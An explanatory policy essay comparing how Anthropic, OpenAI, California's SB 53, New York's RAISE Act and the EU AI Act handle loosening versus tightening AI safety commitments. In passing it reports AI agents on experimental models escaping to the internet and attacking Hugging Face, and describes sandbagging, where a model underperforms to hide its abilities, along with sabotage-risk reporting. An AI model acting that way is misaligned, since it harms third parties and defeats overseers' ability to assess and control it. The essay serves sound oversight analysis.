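# Evidence Standards for Loosening and Tightening AI Safety Commitments

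## Safety commitments and the ways they are loosened

A safety commitment is a company's public statement of what it will or will not do to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems set out their main commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven companies that have since published their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

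Companies often revise their AI safety frameworks. Anthropic reached the ninth version of its framework in under three years. Some revisions tighten a commitment by forbidding or requiring more than before, while others loosen it by allowing something previously forbidden or requiring less. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether loosening a commitment should need stronger evidence than tightening one, and the disagreement depends on a few details of how frameworks operate.

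### From a test to a safeguard

The basic design of an AI safety commitment is a conditional promise. As Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the design in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company states that training a model with a certain level of ability is unsafe unless certain protections are in place. The company therefore needs an evaluation to estimate the model's ability, a capability threshold at which the promise takes effect, and safeguards to apply from that threshold on.

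OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons in words rather than as a test score. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. For biological weapons, testers question the model about five stages of making one, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. For the automated tests, OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would indicate danger.

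The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because a thief could use them to run the model without any filter. OpenAI must also have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A further level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could make a biological threat without human involvement. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

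Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards for a similar threshold, including classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for vetted users, and bounties for outsiders who find a way past the classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that tests the company's biological weapons classifiers by attacking them. Anthropic compared this system with the bounty hunters' efforts between April and September 2026.

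A test score is an imperfect proxy for an ability, and the ability is an imperfect proxy for a harm that nobody wants to observe directly.

### Who has to prove what

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, called rule-out evidence, is harder to get than evidence that it has one. A model that talks a tester through a dangerous procedure can clearly do so, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic (2026) lists, among the shortcomings of its first year under the policy, evaluations that skipped basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought a large underestimate of the model's abilities unlikely.

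Suppose a model scores just below the danger threshold on the biology tests, and the testers suspect that better prompting would have pushed it over. Nobody has shown whether the model is dangerous. A developer that applies safeguards only when a model has been shown to be dangerous would release it without them, while a developer that applies safeguards unless a model has been shown not to be dangerous would apply them. The two developers have the same test result but differ over the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and which side prevails if it is inconclusive.

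The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof, and it determines how much it matters who carries that burden. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold, and let *s* be the probability a claim must reach to count as proved. If the burden is on those who say the model is dangerous, the developer applies safeguards when *p* is at least *s*. If the burden is on those who say it is safe, the developer applies them when *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. When *s* is 0.5, the two rules differ only if *p* is exactly 0.5, so it hardly matters who carries the burden. When *s* is 0.95, a developer following the first rule applies safeguards only if *p* is at least 0.95, while one following the second applies them if *p* is above 0.05, so the two make opposite decisions about every model between those values.

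OpenAI and Anthropic express their standards in words. OpenAI's committee must be "confident" that safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently, and Anthropic refers to a "strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's text, objects that the sections on safeguards leave out the level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint seems fair, because a developer that must prove safety to no particular standard can decide for itself when it has done so.

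The burden of proof can also shift partway through a framework. Under OpenAI's framework, if automated test results stay below the set cutoffs, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. Once a model crosses the capability threshold, however, the committee must be satisfied that the safeguards work. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for the testing stage, requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. It borrowed this approach from the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

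Companies can respond to an inconclusive result more cautiously than their written commitments require. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had made no final finding but tightened security, following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About three weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Anthropic took a middle course in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

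The same questions come up when a company wants to change the framework itself. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed that its original threshold for that ability warranted them. If the evidence for a belief like that is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the old trigger stays or the new text is adopted.

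### Seven ways to loosen

A developer can loosen a commitment at any link between the test and the safeguard, with or without editing the document.

| Way of loosening | Example |
|---|---|
| Raise a threshold | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research, a model able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job, and kept the higher (Williams and Freund) |
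| Narrow its definition | In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a dramatic AI-driven speed-up does not count if overall progress is still constant or slowing |
| Weaken the safeguard behind it | In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop, where it had excluded only some working for states |
| Test less often | In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
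| Turn a binding promise into a goal | In February 2026 Anthropic made protection of model weights against state-level thieves a recommendation to the whole industry (Williams and Freund) |
| Reinterpret the wording | In 2024 Anthropic replaced test tasks named in its policy without amending the policy, though one reading required an amendment |
| Fail to comply | In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late |

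Every row concerns Anthropic, mostly because Anthropic discloses a lot. It keeps a change log going back to the first version and has published a list of its own lapses. A company that recorded less would supply fewer examples, regardless of what it had done. OpenAI also loosened its commitments in 2025, when it narrowed its framework by removing persuasion entirely and leaving that risk to its other policies.

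The rows also differ greatly in importance. A three-day delay is trivial compared with giving up a security requirement. Comparing successive versions of a document will not reveal a reinterpretation or a missed deadline, because neither changes the text.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety projects with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", though it still intends to meet them. It finished the automated attack system described above almost three months early. If it had finished late, it would have had to report the delay, but it would not have broken a promise.

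A developer that leaves safeguards off because its tests put a model below the threshold is applying its framework as written, not loosening it, although whether the tests deserve that much trust is a separate question. Ending a temporary commitment when its built-in end condition is met is not loosening either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30, 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. The pause was a tightening. Ending it once the measures have caught up would complete it, but ending it sooner would be a loosening.

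### Telling which way a change goes

Companies rarely loosen one commitment without changing others. The most discussed case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This promise concerned absolute risk, the risk Anthropic's own models pose whatever other developers do. The rewrite dropped the promise and allowed arguments from marginal risk, the risk a company's models add to what other developers' models already pose. But Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and took on new duties, chiefly to publish a Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' catastrophic risks, every three to six months. Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to the rewrite as "rather negative" and their later view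 of the same document as more positive.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 divided readers in much the same way. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium risk", and found experts split, with some praising the clearer risk categories and others worried. (That text may not last much longer. OpenAI has begun to rewrite it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

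The word "clarification" does not show whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment. In March 2025 Anthropic described a revision as a minor update "clarifying" which thresholds called for stronger safeguards. The revision tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research. Readers had noticed that the wording could cover AI that doubled researchers' productivity, or only AI that doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to reach because doubling what goes into research need not double what comes out. On its website Anthropic denied that this significantly changed the substance, but in its change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes". In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless determined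 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

Whatever a change is called, it loosens a commitment if it permits something that was forbidden before, and tightens it if it forbids something that was permitted. This test applies to one clause and one specific act at a time. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened one clause by allowing itself to deploy a model able to replace an entry-level researcher without writing an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks. It tightened another by no longer allowing itself to go a year without publishing a Risk Report. The two changes do not cancel out under this test, which also does not determine whether either was wise. Where the old wording had two reasonable readings, as with the pace of research, the change counts as a loosening relative to the stricter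 reading, and its description should note the ambiguity.

Exceptions in the old text also matter. Anthropic's promise to hold back had what Williams and Freund call an "escape clause," which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. If a rival is close behind and no outsider can judge its safeguards, the old text, read plainly, required Anthropic to keep its own safeguards up because it could not show that the rival's were worse. The new text allows Anthropic to go ahead in the same situation, because it cannot show that the rival's safeguards are good. By the test, this is a loosening, and it comes entirely from moving the burden of proof.

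## What company frameworks require before a change

Anthropic moved that burden of proof by amending its policy. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, covers amendments in one short clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The Board of Directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

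The clause specifies who acts and by when, but it sets no standard for what the proposers have to show, so the chief executive could bring the Board a long technical study or a single paragraph. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic does set such standards, calling for a "strong argument" that a dangerous model is safe and for "very high evidentiary standards" in risk analyses that an AI system might have manipulated.

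The required procedure also doesn't depend on whether a change tightens or loosens a commitment. In the July 2026 update, Anthropic tightened one rule by committing to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report. It loosened another by promising the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Both changes went through the same procedure, and the clause doesn't require the Board to vote on them separately.

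A clause that treats loosening and tightening alike still favors the existing text, because the old wording stays if the Board is unconvinced. This protects lax rules as well as strict ones. Who can propose a change probably matters more. Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes, so a trustee or employee who wants a stricter threshold has to persuade them first. The people who answer for the cost of a safeguard therefore decide whether the Board sees a proposal at all, although a board can pressure its chief executive.

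The Trust has less say over amendments than over some decisions about models. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both the Board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. To amend the policy, however, the Board only has to consult the Trust. Under the policy, the Board could therefore remove the Trust's veto over those reports even if the Trust objected.

Anthropic's framework does not require outside review of amendments. It does require outside review of a Risk Report when the Trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic has since declared that threshold met, so heavy redaction alone would now trigger a review. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer could discover that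 the Board never voted on a change, but would not examine whether the change was justified. Employees can report violations anonymously, but a loosening the Board has properly approved is not a violation.

The public may learn of a change only on the day it takes effect, since the clause provides for no notice period and no comments. Anthropic has posted marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, which make an unannounced edit easy to spot. It lists none for the February 2026 rewrite, perhaps because nearly every line would be marked. The change log covers that rewrite in two sentences that refer readers to a separate announcement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes beyond what the policy requires, with a section on the policy changes since the previous report, including the revised thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons.

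### OpenAI's route to an update

Williams and Freund note that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, but its process for changing its framework is different. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group receives regular reviews of research on emerging risks and judges whether there is "sufficient evidence" to recommend an update. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

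| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, after its research reviews |
| Who approves? | Board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| What evidence? | None specified | "Sufficient evidence", with no level stated |
| When does the public learn? | By the effective date, with a change log | A change log accompanies the new version |
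| Does an outsider review it? | Not the amendment itself | Outside experts give feedback "where appropriate" on which risks to track |
| Does direction matter? | Not in the amendment clause | Not in the rule for recommending updates |

OpenAI at least mentions evidence, though "sufficient" means little until someone says how sure the group has to be, and of what. A more useful guide to how OpenAI would weigh a change is its test for which dangers belong in the framework at all. It gives its full attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. These are capabilities that it measures at each covered release and for which it prepares safeguards. A capability qualifies if its risk meets five criteria:

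1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluations can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

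OpenAI can add a category to its framework only if the capability meets all five criteria, but it can remove a category if just one criterion fails. If the criteria were independent and a capability had a 0.8 chance of meeting each, it would have only about a 0.33 chance of meeting all five. As written, then, the framework makes it harder to add a danger than to remove one. Someone who thinks loosening should require stronger evidence than tightening would want the reverse.

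If nobody knows how to test for a dangerous ability, it fails the measurement criterion, which counts in favor of less protection. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It put this ability among its Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds, because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". However, OpenAI lists a potential response for each of its five Research Categories, and every one would add protection. For self-copying, the response is to make it a Tracked Category.

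On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: the early findings about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such an incident is a reason for OpenAI to tighten its safety rules in its planned rewrite. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that the company's new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%, which creates an ongoing incentive to loosen the rules.

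### Where Anthropic leans against loosening

Anthropic's amendment clause is neutral between loosening and tightening, but the company treats them differently in three narrower places. In one, it promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

Anthropic's promise about changing its Roadmap goals is weakly worded. Because Anthropic promises only to "strive", it could cut a goal and still have kept its word. The word "simply" limits the promise to cases where inability to meet a goal is the only reason for changing it, and a company about to miss a deadline can usually find another reason. The promise also covers only the Roadmap, whose goals were never binding, and the policy names nobody who must approve a change to them.

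Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes on the Roadmap's own page, so anyone can see how the promise has worked out. The log gained twelve entries between April and October 2026. Several report finished work or new goals, including goals for the physical security of data centers. At least three made a goal weaker or later:

- On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research by four and a half months. It said the same resources would do more for safety in a broader security upgrade. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.
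- On July 10 it "clarified" a goal about Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, which will normally be later.
- On October 19 it retired its alignment goal, acknowledging that some adversarial testing of its own safety arguments had been less extensive than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a check on samples of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews were missing. A recent re-run again flagged nothing.

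Anthropic did not cite inability in any of the three, though its doubts about isolated networks come close. It therefore kept the promise as worded, and it is hard to think of a realistic case in which Anthropic would have to admit breaking it. The reasons it gave vary widely in quality. It offered thin evidence for the training-data check, since a check may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because it is bad at finding things. For the postponement, it offered a judgment about priorities that no outsider can test. Anthropic has not yet replaced the retired alignment goal, so the Roadmap currently contains no dated goal for alignment.

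The promise is more binding when a goal includes its own test. Anthropic archives old goals in their original wording, and its February 2026 goal for automated attacks on its classifiers required findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those of its bounty hunters. In October it reported results for eight questions across three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. If it had won only six, readers could have compared that result with the original wording and recognized any attempt to weaken the goal. For most goals Anthropic also decides what counts as success, which is why Williams and Freund describe it as "grading its own homework".

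A different clause covers safeguards already in use. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This discourages loosening more strongly than the Roadmap promise does, because it concerns a change's effect rather than its motive. To make such an attempt, Anthropic must first assess whether a change would raise risk.

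Still, Anthropic can keep the promise even if its attempt fails. Suppose it wants to replace a costly filter with a cheaper one, studies the matter seriously, and cannot tell whether the cheaper filter is worse. It has made the attempt, so it may switch. If the burden of proof lay on loosening, Anthropic would have to keep the old filter. The word "significantly" leaves another gap, because small increases compound. Five changes that each raised a risk by 10% would together raise it by about 61%, and whether the clause covers that total depends on whether Anthropic compares the risk with its level before the latest change or before the first.

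The "strong attempt" does not cover temporary changes, and there is no limit on how long "temporary" can last. Anthropic must still report noteworthy temporary changes and their effect on risk. However, a Risk Report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic relaxed a safeguard the day after the date covered by one report, the public might not read about it until about seven months later.

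The firmest of the three commitments applies to the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections. Specific measures may change, but Anthropic "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", with classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. This commitment does not use the word "strive" or allow exceptions for good reasons. To replace a measure, Anthropic has to believe that the new one is at least as strong, which is close to a burden of proof on loosening. The policy does not say how to establish this. Anthropic's automated attack system could help by testing the old and new classifiers on the same questions, but the policy does not require such a comparison.

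This floor has limits. Anthropic promises to keep up the rigor of its protections but declines to guarantee how well they will work against attackers who adapt. Williams and Freund count this promise among Anthropic's few explicitly unilateral commitments, which they call "relatively modest". All three commitments are also in documents that Anthropic can rewrite. As Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy. To lower the floor, the Board would have to approve an amendment under the neutral clause, but it would need no more evidence than for a minor correction.

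### Classifying a model and moving the line

When a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it applies its framework without changing the text. At Anthropic, this decision requires published evidence but usually no Board vote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decisions on a Risk Report and on any deployment that follows from it, and the Board and the Trust learn of them afterwards. The report must include test results, a description of the safeguards and how well they work, and the reasoning behind the company's view of the risk. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model too. Amending the framework requires a Board vote but no published evidence.

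Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a typical classification. Its judgments are specific enough for a reader to dispute. Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, at which a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. On automated research, Anthropic cited outside testing by METR that agreed with its own. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had left it less sure.

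Anthropic had revised the threshold for new weapons about three months earlier, in May 2026. In the change log, it gave one clause of explanation, that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That may well be right, and Anthropic returned to the subject in the August Risk Report. But for a model near the threshold, presenting evidence that the model falls below it can produce the same result as having the Board move it. A company short of evidence would find it easier to move the threshold, provided its directors agreed.

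The Board's vote offers some protection, since directors may be less eager than executives to ship a particular model. Williams and Freund suggest extending that protection to classifications by requiring the Board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level, which they expect to add little burden. Another reform would apply the evidence rules for classifications to amendments, so that anyone proposing to move a threshold would have to publish which recent models the change affects and what it does to their risk. For some amendments, there would be little to report. For example, no experiment can settle whether "acceleration" should refer to researchers' productivity or to the pace of progress, though a company could still say which of its models would count under each meaning.

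A company can also loosen a commitment, to a smaller degree, through interpretation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy does not require the Board to approve them. If a threshold has two reasonable readings, the officer can adopt the laxer one without an amendment.

OpenAI has a firmer rule for doubtful test results than for doubtful changes to its framework. If a model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on a test in a way that hides what it can do, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, so doubt counts toward caution. Its rule for updating the framework depends on "sufficient evidence" but does not specify which way doubt should count.

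Classifying a model can require a company to write new rules for it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, without amending its framework. But the framework does not list the safeguards a Critical model needs, so OpenAI then had to write the standard Astra would have to meet, while the finished model was waiting for it.

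## What the law requires before a change

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's voluntary policy specifies how strong the evidence for a change must be. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a reason when they change their safety framework, but it doesn't set a standard for how good that reason must be.

### A published reason in California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights. The Carnegie Endowment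 (2025) notes that the law lets developers choose their own standards but requires them to follow the standards they choose.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The rule is the same whether the change loosens or tightens the framework.

SB 53 defines neither "material" nor "justification". A company could write that it dropped a test because a better one had replaced it, or because the test was slowing down releases, and either would be a justification in the ordinary sense. A court might expect more, since judges must interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, which include giving the public accurate information. Until a case arises, the company decides what is enough. It also decides which changes are material, so it can call an edit a clarification and leave it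 unexplained unless someone objects.

Because the 30 days start when the change is made, the public may learn of a loosening only after it has taken effect. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires publication by the effective date. SB 53 also requires that, by the day a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. A reader who compares that summary with the old framework might notice a missing step before the justification is published.

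SB 53 is stricter about developers' honesty than about the quality of their reasons for a change. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company would break this rule if it justified a higher threshold by citing tests it had never run, but not if it truthfully cited a rival's release schedule. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe the kind of material removed and explain why. A company would probably redact its evidence for changing a biological weapons threshold, often for good reason.

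California's SB 53 assigns burdens of proof in whistleblower lawsuits but places no comparable burden on a company that changes its framework. The act bars companies from retaliating when employees who manage serious risks report dangers or violations. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

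A company could set the missing evidence standard itself. The law requires the company to describe in its framework how it makes updates, including any criteria that trigger them, and to follow that description. If a company wrote that it would raise a capability threshold only on strong evidence, raising one on weak evidence would violate the law. The company could amend its rule first, but it would have to publish an awkward justification for no longer needing strong evidence.

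*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law, presents this light approach as a response to uncertainty. Regulating too early could entrench ineffective policies, and waiting could leave society exposed. Under SB 53, companies therefore design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, the justification for a change mainly informs future policymakers, and the change does not have to pass any test.

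### Penalties and enforcement so far

A developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to these duties, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. One required annual third-party audits of compliance, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis of the final bill. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank FPF, adds that they also removed the Attorney General's power to make rules on key definitions. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic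 way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

California's first major occasion to use SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

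California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. One allegation, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, resembles a violation of SB 53. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are accurate, the Attorney General had trouble getting the facts about attacks that were already public, and would probably have more trouble checking the reasons for a small edit to a framework.

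The lawsuit and a watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex both concern whether a company followed its rules. Neither would settle how good a company's reason for changing those rules must be. The Attorney General and a state senator have since introduced a bill for stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

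### New York and the European code of practice

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's text closely. The amended act includes the same duty to publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, and it also treats loosening and tightening alike. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law built around safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

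The comparable duty in Europe comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must keep a safety and security framework, assess it at least once a year, and attach a change log to each update explaining how and why they changed the framework. They must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. European officials can therefore see a change about three weeks before California's deadline for telling the public.

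The code gives some protection against loosening because it requires a framework to be at least state of the art. OpenAI accepts this requirement in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. If OpenAI dropped a test that leading developers considered essential, its framework might fall below the state of the art, and a sincere explanation in the change log would not fix that. However, other developers help to define the state of the art, so the requirement could weaken if they lowered their standards.

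Under the code, evidence of greater risk also obliges a company to update its report on a model, while a lack of such evidence lets it leave the report alone. As OpenAI describes its duties, it must update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, but it can skip a routine six-monthly update if the model's abilities have not materially changed.

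### Where the AI Act favors caution

Three sets of provisions in the AI Act itself distinguish more explicitly between adding protection and removing it. They govern decisions by the European Commission, the EU's executive, not a company's changes to its own framework.

| Subject | To make the rules stricter | To make the rules laxer |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses (Article 7) | The use is in an area already listed and is at least as risky as the uses on the list | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removing it does not lower overall protection |
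| Exemptions for systems on the list (Article 6) | The Commission must delete an exemption if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is needed to maintain protection | The Commission may add an exemption if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and if overall protection does not fall |
| A model's designation as a systemic risk (Article 52) | The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in the Act | The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" and wait at least six months |

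High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Article 7 makes it hard to add uses to the list of high-risk uses or remove them. Suppose a use poses a significant risk, but less than the other uses on the list. The Commission cannot remove it if it is already listed, because the risk is significant, and cannot add it if it isn't, because the risk is too small by comparison. Removals, unlike additions, are also barred if they would lower overall protection, even with proof that they would save companies a great deal of money.

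Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk duties even though their use is on the list, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission needs the same quality of evidence to add an exemption as to delete one. The rule still favors caution, because the Commission may decline to add an exemption that the evidence supports but must delete one when the evidence shows that it should. A company could copy this design by promising to adopt any stricter threshold that the evidence supports, while keeping the option of refusing a laxer one.

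Article 52 puts the burden of proof on the provider. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, and so in the systemic-risk category. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category unless the provider can demonstrate this. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months to ask for a reassessment, and another six months to ask again if the Commission keeps the designation. The Commission has no similar waiting period before designating a model.

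The requirement of "new" reasons may matter more than the wait. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original test results cannot use this route to present them again, even if it is right. It would have to go to court instead. This stops providers from repeating the same argument, but it also leaves some mistaken designations in place. When Anthropic decided in 2024 to stop treating self-copying as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, a similar rule for company frameworks would have required it to show what it had learned since setting the threshold, not just that it had changed its mind about the old evidence.

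These limits do not bind the EU's legislature, which can rewrite the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Duties for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

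That is a serious practical reason, but it is not evidence about risk. To take job screening off the list, the Commission would have to find that it no longer poses any significant risk. The legislature postponed the duties for every listed use, including job screening, by 16 months without having to make that finding for any of them.

### Two documents, one legal duty

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework but does not specify which document to use. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a new document for this purpose and kept their older policies as voluntary commitments. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its European one. The company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its "own approach" to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier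 Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The companies read the legal duty to justify changes as covering their compliance frameworks, not their better-known voluntary policies. On that reading, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify dropping its promise about absolute risk in February 2026, because that change amended the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained the change at length anyway. OpenAI likewise will not have to give California a justification for its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework unless it also makes a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework.

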